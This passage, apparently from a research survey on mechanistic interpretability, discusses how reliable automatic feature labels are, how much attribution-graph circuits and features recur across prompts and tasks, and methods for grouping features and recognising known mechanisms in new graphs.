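Clarity and responsiveness are Gini coefficients. They rescale the chance that a passage fitting the label activates the feature more strongly than a control passage does, so that 0 means a 50% chance and 1 means 100%. A clarity of 0.77 therefore means about 88%, and 0.64 means 82%. Purity uses a different scale, but a perfect score is also 1.

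The scores fall sharply between the top 50 and the top 100, which is the budget that the cost figures assume. The features ranked between 51 and 100 must have considerably worse labels, at least as judged on Wikipedia. (Some of the docstring features may respond mainly to code, which Wikipedia sentences rarely contain, so these scores could be too pessimistic about how well the labels work on Python.)

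Purity probably matters most to someone reading a graph. The graph contains only active features, so the main danger is that a feature is active for a reason its label leaves out. Purity is also the lowest of the three scores in every row.

In their graph for a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that was active on his name but responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A label based only on the feature's strongest activations would probably be about synergy, which would make no sense in a graph about basketball.

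Even an accurate label may cover several mechanisms. Golimblevskaia and colleagues clustered the passages that activated each feature by what had caused the activation. They found an average of about one cluster per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and close to 3 in layers 12 and 21. Their method may split some single mechanisms into several clusters, but the results suggest that two prompts can activate the same feature through different mechanisms.

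The researchers also looked for features that respond to particular tokens whatever surrounds them, so that a simple label holds in any context. They confirmed such a label for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Neuronpedia's labels scored worse for the remaining features, which tend to depend on context. Stored labels are therefore least reliable for the features most likely to behave differently from one prompt to the next.

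Some labels are wrong from the start. Puri and colleagues found that the text used to label features in Gemma Scope, a set of public dictionaries from Google, lacked certain concepts, including "new line". For a feature that responds to new lines, the explainer was given only unrelated sentences and wrote an incorrect label. Neuronpedia's label was also wrong. When labels are shared, one such mistake can end up in the graphs of everyone who looks up the feature.

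The opposite error occurs when a feature stays inactive on text its label should cover. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested for this with Neuronpedia labels for Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, and 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. He selected features whose labels described the content and that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, then checked whether they were active on other versions of the sentence.

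These features missed 15% of the reworded English sentences and 21% of the Serbian ones at layer 16, and 7% and 30% at layer 53. Serbian can be used to test the effect of script because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. At layer 53, the features missed 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of those in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a leader addressing developing countries, but inactive on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

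The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between languages, because Karne chose the features because they were active on the English and Russian sentences. He also checked only the last token of each sentence, and a related feature may have been active instead.

If another feature does take over, readers of the Serbian graph aren't misled, because the inactive feature isn't in it. But the team has to label its replacement, so prompts with the same meaning can keep adding features to the catalogue, which makes the accumulation curve steeper.

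The same thing can happen within one language. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that split one concept with no clear boundary, including two that are both active on tokens beginning with "sta". Each feature can look fine when scored alone, but the team needs two labels for one concept and can't easily predict which feature a new prompt will activate.

Kim and colleagues also question the scores, because language models both write and grade the labels, and people have typically checked only about a hundred features by hand. Their system collects labels from three models and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, while a person inspects selected features. They acknowledge that the models may agree because they share biases.

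Opinions differ on how much better people are than language models at labelling features. EleutherAI found that the two produced similar labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They had more information than a typical explainer, because they could also see how each feature was connected to others in the graph. They add that even imperfect labels were enough to find significant structure.

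Instead of sampling passages, Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activity of each feature involved in addition over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These plots completely describe what activates the features on those prompts. Few kinds of text are small enough to cover this way, but a team moving to a new kind of prompt can rescore its stored labels on passages that resemble the new prompts. At PIE's prices, rescoring the labels for all 4,400 Llama features would cost less than $103, because the labels already exist.

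## How much of a circuit recurs across prompts and tasks

The catalogue of about 4,400 features that covered 2,000 prompts came from one templated task, so it doesn't show how much recurs beyond that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits across six tasks, at levels of detail from attention heads and whole MLP blocks down to single neurons and features. They checked whether a task's circuits are consistent, meaning that the same units recur from prompt to prompt, and specific, meaning that those units matter more to that task than to others.

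### Scoring recurrence, importance and overlap

In the Addition task, the model must add two-digit numbers, and in Boolean Logic it must evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)". In IOI it must find a name in the prompt, and in CopyColors it must find the colour of an object in the prompt. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are sets of multiple-choice science exam questions. Li and Subramani ran all six tasks on five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one Qwen3 model.

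For each model and task, they extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 prompts. They paired every prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, then scored the units with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). A unit's score is

(a′ − a) · g

Here a and a′ are the unit's activations on the normal and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of the right answer's log-probability. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for a unit that matters. The highest-scoring K% of units form the prompt's circuit, and the main results use K = 10.

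Li and Subramani then repeated the work with relevance patching (RelP). This method also multiplies a difference in activation by a gradient, but it changes the rules for calculating the gradient and needs only one backward pass.

They did all this at two levels. At the component level, the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has 234 to 1,188 of them. At the neuron level, the units are single MLP neurons, and each model has 229,376 to 350,208.

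To measure consistency, they collected the units that appear in at least a share P of a task's 1,000 circuits. This set, S, is the task circuit. Reuse@P is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to it:

Reuse@P = average over prompts of (units in both S and the prompt's circuit) / (units in the prompt's circuit)

If a prompt's circuit has 100 units and 80 of them also appear in at least half of the other circuits, that prompt contributes 80% to Reuse@50%. If each circuit were a random 10% of the units, each unit would appear in about a tenth of the circuits, so Reuse@50% would be zero.

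A unit can recur without affecting the answer, so Li and Subramani also set the whole task circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large part of a model does some damage. They therefore compared the result with a control, a random set of units from outside the circuit with the same number of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the task circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

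The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task after removing that task's own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task after removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy about as much, on average, as removing the task's own.

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. It is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two circuits of 100 units each that share 50 have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or about 0.33.

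### Components recur and neurons mostly do not

The table gives the results for K = 10% and P = 50%. The reuse figures are medians over models and tasks, and the others are means.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse@50% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

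Component reuse falls as the threshold rises, but under EAP-IG, components that appear in all 1,000 of a task's circuits still make up 38.5% of an average circuit. Neuron reuse is below 2% at a threshold of 75% and practically zero at 85%.

Some of the consistency of components would be expected by chance. A circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 24 of the model's 234 components, and nearly all of those selected by EAP-IG are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. If 24 of the 26 blocks were chosen at random, each block would be included 92% of the time, which makes Reuse@50% equal to 100%. The small number of MLP blocks also makes the necessity figures for Gemma hard to interpret, because a circuit with 24 MLP blocks leaves only two for a control set that should have 24.

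IOI circuits do share more heads than they would by chance, however. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average IOI circuit contains about 48 of the model's 672 attention heads, and about 39 heads appear in at least half of the IOI circuits. If heads were chosen at random, each would appear in about 7% of the circuits, and none would come close to half.

Attribution graphs use features, so the results for features matter most here. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments on Gemma-2-2B using EAP-IG and 425,984 features from Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders. Reuse@50% for features was 41% on Addition, 29% on CopyColors, 22% on IOI, and between 2% and 5% on Boolean Logic and the two ARC tasks. For components in the same model, it was at least 91% on every task. Reuse was far higher for features than for neurons only on Addition, where neurons reached 4%.

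On the three tasks with the highest reuse, a dictionary four times the size gave about the same reuse for CopyColors and IOI and slightly less for Addition, although a larger dictionary might be expected to reduce reuse by splitting each feature into several narrower ones. The average task circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons for similar necessity, so using features would leave about a tenth as many units to label.

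Li and Subramani conclude that the features common to many IOI prompts represent the template, while the features that select the right name differ from prompt to prompt. Gemma-2-2B still answered every prompt correctly after they removed the 256 features that appear in at least half of the IOI circuits. When they instead removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the right name became at least 160,000 times less likely. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a prompt's own circuit has more than 1,000 features, so the second test removed more of them. Still, the features that led the model to choose a particular name, such as "Anna", were mostly outside the common set.

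### Recurring parts that serve every task

The specificity gaps show the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own components under EAP-IG does only 0.7 points more damage to that task than removing another task's components. For neurons, the difference is 29.4 points. Features in Gemma-2-2B are similar to neurons, with a gap of 28% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. The pattern also holds when Li and Subramani replace activations with averages instead of zeros.

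Component circuits lack specificity because the circuits for different tasks overlap heavily. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and in one of the Gemma models the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI are identical. For neuron circuits, the index between different tasks never exceeds 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, which draw on the same kind of exam question and have an index between 0.35 and 0.56.

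Li and Subramani tried to isolate the mechanism specific to a task by selecting the components that appear in every circuit for that task but not in every circuit for another. This worked for Addition, where removing these components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on that task and 25% of the accuracy on the others. For each of the other five tasks, removing the selected components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

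Changes in reuse during training give another reason to be cautious about interpreting recurring components. Li and Subramani measured reuse in OLMo-2-1B, using published checkpoints from throughout its training. With a threshold of 95%, component reuse was highest during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then fell, and stayed below 27% on every task for most of the main training run. At the peak, the model's accuracy was still around chance on most of the tasks, so the recurring components are very unlikely to have been a mechanism for solving them.

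Finer units therefore reveal more about a task but recur less often. Because of superposition, a model can use the same MLP block for unrelated purposes on two prompts. Knowing that the block in layer 5 contributed to both a sum and a science question explains very little about how the model answered either. The low overlap between the two tasks' neuron circuits suggests that different neurons were involved. A team that works with components soon runs out of new ones, so U(N) in the cost formula levels off after a few hundred units. But c, the cost of understanding one unit, becomes very large, because a full account of one MLP block would have to cover everything the block does.

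The choice of attribution method also affects which units appear to recur. On the same prompts, the component scores from EAP-IG and RelP have an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The task circuits they produce have a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks are more alike than circuits found with the two methods for the same task. Both methods show the same general pattern of consistent components and specific neurons, but a team that switched from one to the other would have to redo much of its catalogue of circuits.

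All of these results come from small models and tasks with short answers. Li and Subramani didn't test tasks with several steps or long outputs, and they didn't use cross-layer transcoders, the dictionaries used to build most attribution graphs.

### Why a low Reuse@50% can go with cheap labels

Labeling a feature once can still explain its role in many prompts, even when Reuse@50% is only a few percent. A feature for the name "Jacob" is active only on prompts that mention Jacob, so it will never be active on half of the prompts, but the same label applies to every prompt that does mention him.

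Suppose each prompt uses 100 features from a pool of 5,000, all equally likely. Each feature then appears in about 2% of prompts, far below the 50% threshold, so Reuse@50% is zero. But 2,000 prompts contain 200,000 feature occurrences and only 5,000 features to label, so the team uses each label 40 times on average.

Suppose instead that each prompt has 90 features that appear in every prompt and 10 that appear in no other. Reuse@50% is 90%, but after 2,000 prompts the team has had to label 20,000 features in addition to the 90 common ones.

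| | Even pool | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse@50% | 0% | 90% |
| Typical Jaccard index of two prompts | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Distinct features after 2,000 prompts | 5,000 | 20,090 |
| Average uses per label | 40 | 10 |
| Labelling time at one minute each | 83 hours | 335 hours |

The case with no measured reuse takes a quarter as much labeling as the fixed-core case. Its total also stops growing once every feature in the pool has been labeled, whereas each new prompt in the fixed-core case adds 10 more features to label.

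A formula shows where the difference comes from. If pᵢ is again the share of prompts that use unit i, and all circuits are the same size, then

Reuse@50% = (sum of the pᵢ that are at least 0.5) / (sum of all the pᵢ)

Reuse@50% treats a unit that appears in 2% of prompts the same as one that appears in a single prompt. Over 2,000 prompts, however, a label for the first unit can be used 40 times, so it is much more worth the effort than a label that can be used only once.

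Li and Subramani's neuron circuits are a real example of low Reuse@50% alongside frequent use. Each circuit contains 10% of the model's neurons, so 1,000 circuits contain 100 times as many occurrences as there are neurons. Any neuron that appears at all must therefore appear in at least 100 circuits on average, even though Reuse@50% is only about 4%. (This follows from the size of the circuits and would be true of random ones, so it is no evidence that the model has reusable mechanisms.)

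The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for features. A circuit in Li and Subramani's experiment has between about 1,070 and 3,110 features, and the dictionary has no more than 425,984. Over 1,000 prompts, each feature that appears must therefore appear at least 2.5 to 7 times on average, depending on circuit size. The real average could be far higher, but it can't be determined from Reuse@P, because the lowest threshold is 50% and features that appear in a smaller share of prompts count as zero.

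To tell whether reuse reduces the work of explaining a model, we need the number of distinct features in all the circuits combined, which the accumulation curve plots. Chen and colleagues' figure of 4,400 is such a count, but only for IOI prompts.

Reuse@P is better suited to testing whether one fixed circuit can describe how a model does a task. Its low values for neurons and features are evidence against such a simple global account. If very few features appear in most of a task's prompts, no single diagram of features will fit them all, however easy the features are to label.

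### Earlier evidence that tasks share heads

The case for reuse predates these measurements and began with attention heads. By 2023, researchers had worked out a handful of circuits by hand, each for one narrow task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) described the worst case, in which a model handles every task in its own way and a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

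They started from the IOI circuit, which other researchers had found in the smallest GPT-2 model, and confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has a similar one. In the prompt about Anna and Tom, some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads move this information to the last position, where they reduce attention to "Tom". Mover heads copy the name they attend to, and because they now attend less to "Tom", they copy "Anna".

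Merullo and colleagues compared this with Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. The wording is very different from IOI's, but both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and copy something from earlier in the prompt. To find the circuit, they replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from an altered prompt, and worked backwards from the heads that directly affected the answer.

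Of the 32 most important attention heads in the IOI and Colored Objects circuits combined, 25 were in both, for a Jaccard index of 0.78. The same heads detected the repetition, and many of the same mover heads copied the answer. IOI alone used three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of the repeated name. Colored Objects alone used three "content gatherer" heads, which direct the mover heads' attention toward certain tokens rather than away from them.

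Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the heads still worked together as they do on IOI. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their effect over all the colours. The team raised accuracy to 93.7% by adjusting four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave more like the IOI circuit. The later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit.

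Studies of more closely related tasks also found shared circuits. Li and Subramani cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that several sequence-continuation tasks rely on a common sub-circuit. They also cite Mondorf and colleagues (2025), who found overlapping circuits for similar string edits and combined them to represent more complex edits.

Li and Subramani object that none of these studies distinguishes between two explanations of overlap. Two tasks may share components because the model solves them with the same algorithm, or because the model needs those components for every task. Their own component circuits overlap heavily even for Addition and ARC, which have no obvious algorithm in common.

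The objection has less force against Merullo and colleagues than against a bare count of shared components. Their 32 units are all attention heads, whereas MLP blocks account for most of the overlap that Li and Subramani found. Merullo and colleagues also point out that in the smallest GPT-2, a published circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, so circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. Their intervention also gives evidence of a shared function, which a count of heads cannot do. But a single contrasting task in a different model is a weak control, and they acknowledge having no exact way to quantify overlap.

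Even if the objection is right and some parts serve every task, those parts are worth explaining because one explanation will be useful on every prompt. Li and Subramani raise this possibility themselves and suggest that such parts may help models generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found 17 components that belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Three are attention heads, each with a role that can be described briefly. One sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common behaviour called an attention sink. Another attends to the items that matter for the task, which are the digits in Addition, the true and false values in Boolean Logic, and the names in IOI.

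A description such as "attends to the items the question is about" would save time in all of those tasks, but it wouldn't explain why the answer to a particular sum is 110. The other 14 common components are MLP blocks, and nobody has yet described what they contribute.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested reuse by selecting heads in one setting and removing them in another. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts with different numbers of the letters B and C and measured how the numbers changed its preference between "yes" and "no". They picked eight heads that carried this effect. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points,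 compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

The heads were selected without any natural-language prompts, so the result is good evidence that they do something useful in both settings. A set of heads kept most of its effect when Li and colleagues reworded the request for an answer in the letter prompts. Even within those prompts, though, transfer was mixed when they rearranged the letters. Some sets transferred well, while others reproduced the effect so badly that not intervening would have come closer to it. The control also used random heads rather than heads that matter to an unrelated task, so general-purpose heads could produce the same result.

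### Caching circuits for editing facts

Some researchers want to reuse whole circuits to save computing time. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a fact, such as who leads a country. Edited models often state the new fact correctly but fail to use it in questions that need a second step. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by finding the circuit for such a two-step question and changing only the weights inside it, but this requires a separate circuit for every fact.

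Zhao and colleagues compared 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large, each built from the 3,000 connections that scored highest under EAP-IG. They calculated the Jaccard index for all 19,900 pairs. As a baseline, they drew random sets of components of the same sizes as the circuits in each pair. The real circuits overlapped substantially more than the random sets. They suggest that future systems could store some representative circuits and use them as a starting point for new facts, refining them where necessary.

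The baseline shows that the overlap doesn't come from the size of the circuits alone, but the circuits could still overlap in parts that GPT-2 Large uses for everything, because a random set is no more likely to include those parts than any others. Ruling that out would require comparing the circuits with others from unrelated tasks, as Li and Subramani did. For editing, a more direct test would be to edit one fact using the circuit for another and measure how much accuracy falls. Zhao and colleagues did show that the choice of connections matters. In a test on 1,000 facts, editing the selected circuits gave 68% accuracy on questions with several steps, against 15% for random connections and 26% for all the MLP blocks.

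If caching works, it will mainly save computing time, as transferring circuits between models would. The saving is valuable for editing, where no person needs to read the circuit.

### Features that recur in graphs of a concept

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. These graphs trace what raised or lowered the probe's score, whereas an ordinary attribution graph traces what made the model choose a word. They used a CLT for Gemma-2-2B and 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

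The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that the graphs differ at the periphery but share a stable core. The ratio probably overstates how much the graphs share, because a feature that appears in only one or two of 100 prompts can't help much in predicting scores across all of them. The best predictors were therefore bound to be more common than average.

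The individual frequencies are more informative. Two features each appeared in about half of the toxicity prompts, while several of the main features for truthfulness appeared in only 14 to 21 prompts out of 100. None of these truthfulness features would count towards Reuse@50%, but a label for each one would still be useful in about one in every five to seven prompts.

Changing what the graph explains can reduce reuse even when the prompt stays the same. On the toxicity prompts, graphs for the probe averaged about 356 nodes and graphs for the next word averaged about 513, with about 166 in both. Someone who had labelled the next-word graph would therefore recognise a little under half of the nodes in the probe graph.

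The most important feature for predicting the sentiment probe's score appeared in 87 of the 100 prompts, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues think it represents the style of a film review, so it reveals little about sentiment, much as the common IOI features reveal little about the right name. It was also one of the two main features for toxicity, where they describe it as responding to expletives and slurs. Film reviews rarely contain slurs, so that label can't be complete, and a team that reused the label would misread most of the sentiment graphs.

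## Recognising a known mechanism in a new prompt

Someone who understands the Dallas graph can read the Oakland graph quickly, but only if they notice that both go from a city to a state to a capital. A program that compared the graphs feature by feature would find much less in common, because the Texas and "say Austin" features are absent from the Oakland graph. The same mechanism can recur with many different features, and a team that doesn't recognise it will work it out again.

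### Feature splitting and absorption

A dictionary has no natural level of detail. When researchers train a larger one, several narrow features may replace a single broad one, which is known as feature splitting.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" feature using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which "during" comes next. Features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. This was a small test of one word, but an analyst would expect to recognise exactly this kind of feature.

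A team becomes familiar with features more slowly when they are split into narrower ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 involves a step that makes the model say "during". If a single feature carries out this step, a team that has explained 10,000 prompts has almost certainly labelled it. If 20 narrower features share the work equally, with one active each time, each appears in one prompt in 20,000, and the team has probably seen only about 8 of them. The next time the step occurs, there is a 61% chance that its feature is new to the team.

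Feature absorption causes a different problem, because it makes general features miss some of the cases they should cover. Training penalises having many features active at once, so if a dictionary has a feature for New York, the penalty can be lower when that feature also represents the fact that New York is a US city. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the general feature then covers US cities except New York and Los Angeles. An analyst who looks for the general feature in a graph about New York won't find it, and may wrongly conclude that the model used a different mechanism.

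A smaller dictionary might reduce splitting, but it would also leave more of the computation in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations better and that their features scored higher on automatic tests of interpretability. Training a larger dictionary can therefore help a team explain more of each prompt, but splitting can make it harder to recognise mechanisms from earlier prompts.

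It is uncertain how much a larger dictionary makes a known mechanism harder to recognise in a new prompt. In Li and Subramani's tests, a larger dictionary hardly reduced reuse, but they counted only features that appear in at least half of a task's prompts, which are the ones least likely to be narrow.

### Grouping features by hand

The usual remedy is to group features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. They go into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here and all three promote the same later features.

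The researchers grouped features that were active in similar contexts, had similar effects on the output or had similar connections, depending on the claim they were testing. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and push later features in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by what they write to the residual stream or by how they connect, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

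Grouping features into supernodes allows "say 'during'" to be the same step in twelve graphs, even if the group contains different features in each. But someone still has to decide that the twelve groups represent the same step. A stored list of each group's features isn't enough, because the group a feature belongs to depends on the prompt, as with the Texas feature that also concerns law.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping probably loses information and makes it hard to study how well mechanisms generalise across prompts. An analyst who expects to see the Dallas mechanism can also choose groups that resemble it, and the diagram will then look like a match even if the model used a different mechanism.

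### Probe prompting

Fixed rules would leave less room for this kind of judgement. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, groups features by how they respond to a set of short test sentences, called probes. (Birardi and Paulo's program is a later version of this one.)

The program keeps the features with the most influence on the answer. A language model then proposes concepts that might be involved, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and writes probes about them for a person to check. For a prompt about Wilmington, one probe is "A major city in Delaware, USA is Wilmington". The program runs the probes through the model and records the word on which each feature peaks. It also calculates how concentrated the feature's activity is:

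concentration = (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

Each feature then gets one of four roles:

- A word detector peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes.
- A concept detector is active on several related words, such as an artist's name and the titles of his paintings.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the sentence, with a median concentration below 0.45.
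- A "say X" feature is in layer 7 or later and peaks on words such as "is" and "the" in at least half of the probes. The program names it after a nearby content word, usually the one that follows.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. These names can be more useful than the stored labels. One feature in the Dallas graph had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture", but the program named it "(texas) related". The text that activated it most strongly was a Texas government document that also mentions Austin.

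Birardi applied the method to five prompts on Gemma-2-2B. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, features in the same group peaked on the same word 42.5% of the time, compared with 18.3% for groups based on the similarity of activations. This comparison favours the method, which uses peak words to form its groups. The simplified graphs also left out part of the computation. On average, 54% of the influence from the input words to the answer ran entirely through the chosen features, compared with 70% in the full graphs.

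Birardi also checked which of 39 features from the Dallas graph recurred in the Oakland graph. Of the model's 26 layers, the 25 features that recurred came on average from layer 6, and the 14 that did not came on average from layer 16. Birardi takes this as evidence that early layers do general work and later ones specialise.

But the 64% transfer rate mostly measures the prompts' shared wording. A language model's internal state at each position depends only on the words up to that point, and the Dallas and Oakland prompts are identical until the name of the city. Any feature active on "capital", "state" or "containing" in one prompt must therefore be equally active in the other, and many of the 25 features represent these words. The features that didn't transfer were mainly "say X" features, such as those for Austin.

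Probe prompting could help with recognition if the response patterns of features from different graphs could be compared. The program currently generates new probes for each prompt, so the patterns come from different sentences. A fixed set of probes would solve this, but would miss concepts it doesn't cover. The probes also need to be in the right language. English probes produced no valid groups for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit" until Birardi added French ones.

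### Rephrasing the prompt or editing the fact

If a mechanism handles a fact rather than a particular sentence, its features should recur when the wording changes. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) introduces a tool that pools each feature's score over rephrasings of the same fact, but does not evaluate the tool.

Any pooled score has to balance a feature's breadth (the number of rephrasings in which it matters) against its peak (how much it matters where it matters most). Ranking by breadth favours general features and would miss the narrow "during" features. Ranking by peak would keep those, but also features that matter only because of an odd turn of phrase. Because of feature splitting, a mechanism can be present in every rephrasing while each of its features has low breadth.

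In their main method, Friedman and Song trace the same prompt before and after changing the model, using the same dictionary both times, and flag the features whose activation changes. For example, they edit the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

Across 500 edits of this kind, features that counted as newly active made up about 94% of the edited model's graph. Friedman and Song measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should have left alone, and set a threshold that 99% of those changes fell below. Only 14% of the graph exceeded that threshold. Anyone comparing two graphs needs a baseline like this, because a raw list of differences can include nearly every feature even when only one fact has changed.

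The flagged features affected the answer. Friedman and Song took the top 5% of newly active features, without applying the threshold, and added them to the unedited model on 24 facts. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen only by their influence in the graph. The features chosen by influence suppressed the old answer about as well or better. Single features rarely changed the answer, which Friedman and Song attribute to concepts being split across several features.

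The method is limited because the dictionary was trained on the original model and works worst on the edited facts, which the edit is meant to reveal. On those facts, the share of influence that the dictionary's features could account for typically fell by about 0.3, while it hardly changed on other prompts.

### Nested dictionaries and connection patterns

Training a different kind of dictionary might avoid the need to group features afterwards. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each trained to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. The smallest can hold only general features, and if narrower features outside it absorbed these, its reconstruction would get worse. An analyst could then use the general features to recognise a mechanism and the narrow ones to fill in the details.

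Ameisen and colleagues mention this as a possible solution, along with methods that combine related features after training, but they report no tests of either. Repeating the "during" test with a nested dictionary would show whether any feature was active on all twelve prompts.

Researchers can also compare graphs only by how their features connect, ignoring what the features mean. In the Dallas graph, Dallas promotes Austin both directly and through Texas, a pattern called a feedforward loop. Software can count how often each pattern of three connected nodes occurs in each graph and compare the totals.

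These counts are easy to compute, and they don't change when Texas features are replaced by California ones. But feedforward loops are common in attribution graphs for all kinds of tasks, because connections only run forwards through the model and pruned graphs are dense, so one feature often reaches another by several routes. Finding the same pattern in two graphs is therefore weak evidence that the model answered both prompts in the same way. Researchers could still use pattern counts to find unusual graphs to read.

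### Annotating graphs with a language model

The most direct way to save human time is to have a language model group the features. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches of 50, and merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585.

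The pipeline's feature groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. One language model wrote a short description of each group, and another used the description to try to pick out a member of the group from ten features. It succeeded for 67% of the human groups and 81% of the pipeline's groups of similar size, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. When the model had to identify passages that activate features in the group, it scored 82% for both kinds of group.

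These scores measure whether a group has a clear theme, not whether the pipeline and the human annotators grouped the same features. The comparison also favours the pipeline, because it groups features by their descriptions and is then tested on descriptions. People also use the connections between features. The pipeline ignores these connections, as well as each feature's layer and position in the prompt.

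Features in different steps of a mechanism can look alike. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. The two kinds of feature are active in similar passages, but one comes before the other in the calculation. Patel and colleagues found that their pipeline's labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known steps.

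The pipeline did better on the Dallas-type questions, finding the intermediate place in 97 of 100. In two of the three failures, it missed features for that place that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it had found lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it.

In the open-ended search, annotating the 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia snippets would have cost about $50, at $0.05 each, not counting the fee for the model that selected ten for review. People would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph. Besides the river example, the researchers found one other graph interesting. The prompt was about an Academy Award for the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*, and the graph had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other award categories, all active before the model chose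 "Animated".

### Separating automation from reuse

None of this saving came from reuse. When the pipeline groups features, it receives the current prompt, the model's likely answers and descriptions of the current features, but nothing from earlier graphs. The thousandth graph therefore takes as much work as the first, however many of its features have appeared before.

In the cost formula, automation lowers c, the effort of understanding a new unit, and r, the work that every prompt needs. Feature reuse limits U(N), the number of units to understand. Recognising a whole mechanism could also lower r, because checking a known explanation should take less time than working out a new one.

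A falling average cost isn't enough to tell the two apart, especially if the team switches to a better or cheaper annotator. An experiment could separate them by fixing the annotator and the dictionary and varying only which earlier findings the annotator is given. One group of runs would get no earlier findings, a second would get findings on related prompts, and a third would get findings of the same length on unrelated prompts. The third group is necessary because any worked examples might help the annotator, even if none of the mechanisms recurred.

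Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person takes 120 minutes per prompt and the annotator takes 20 minutes without a store, 18 with the unrelated store and 11 with the related one. Automation then saves 100 minutes, worked examples save 2 more and reuse saves another 7. If reuse accumulates, the 7 minutes saved by reuse should rise as the store grows. Repeating the experiment on a random mix of prompts would show whether this saving extends beyond one type of question.

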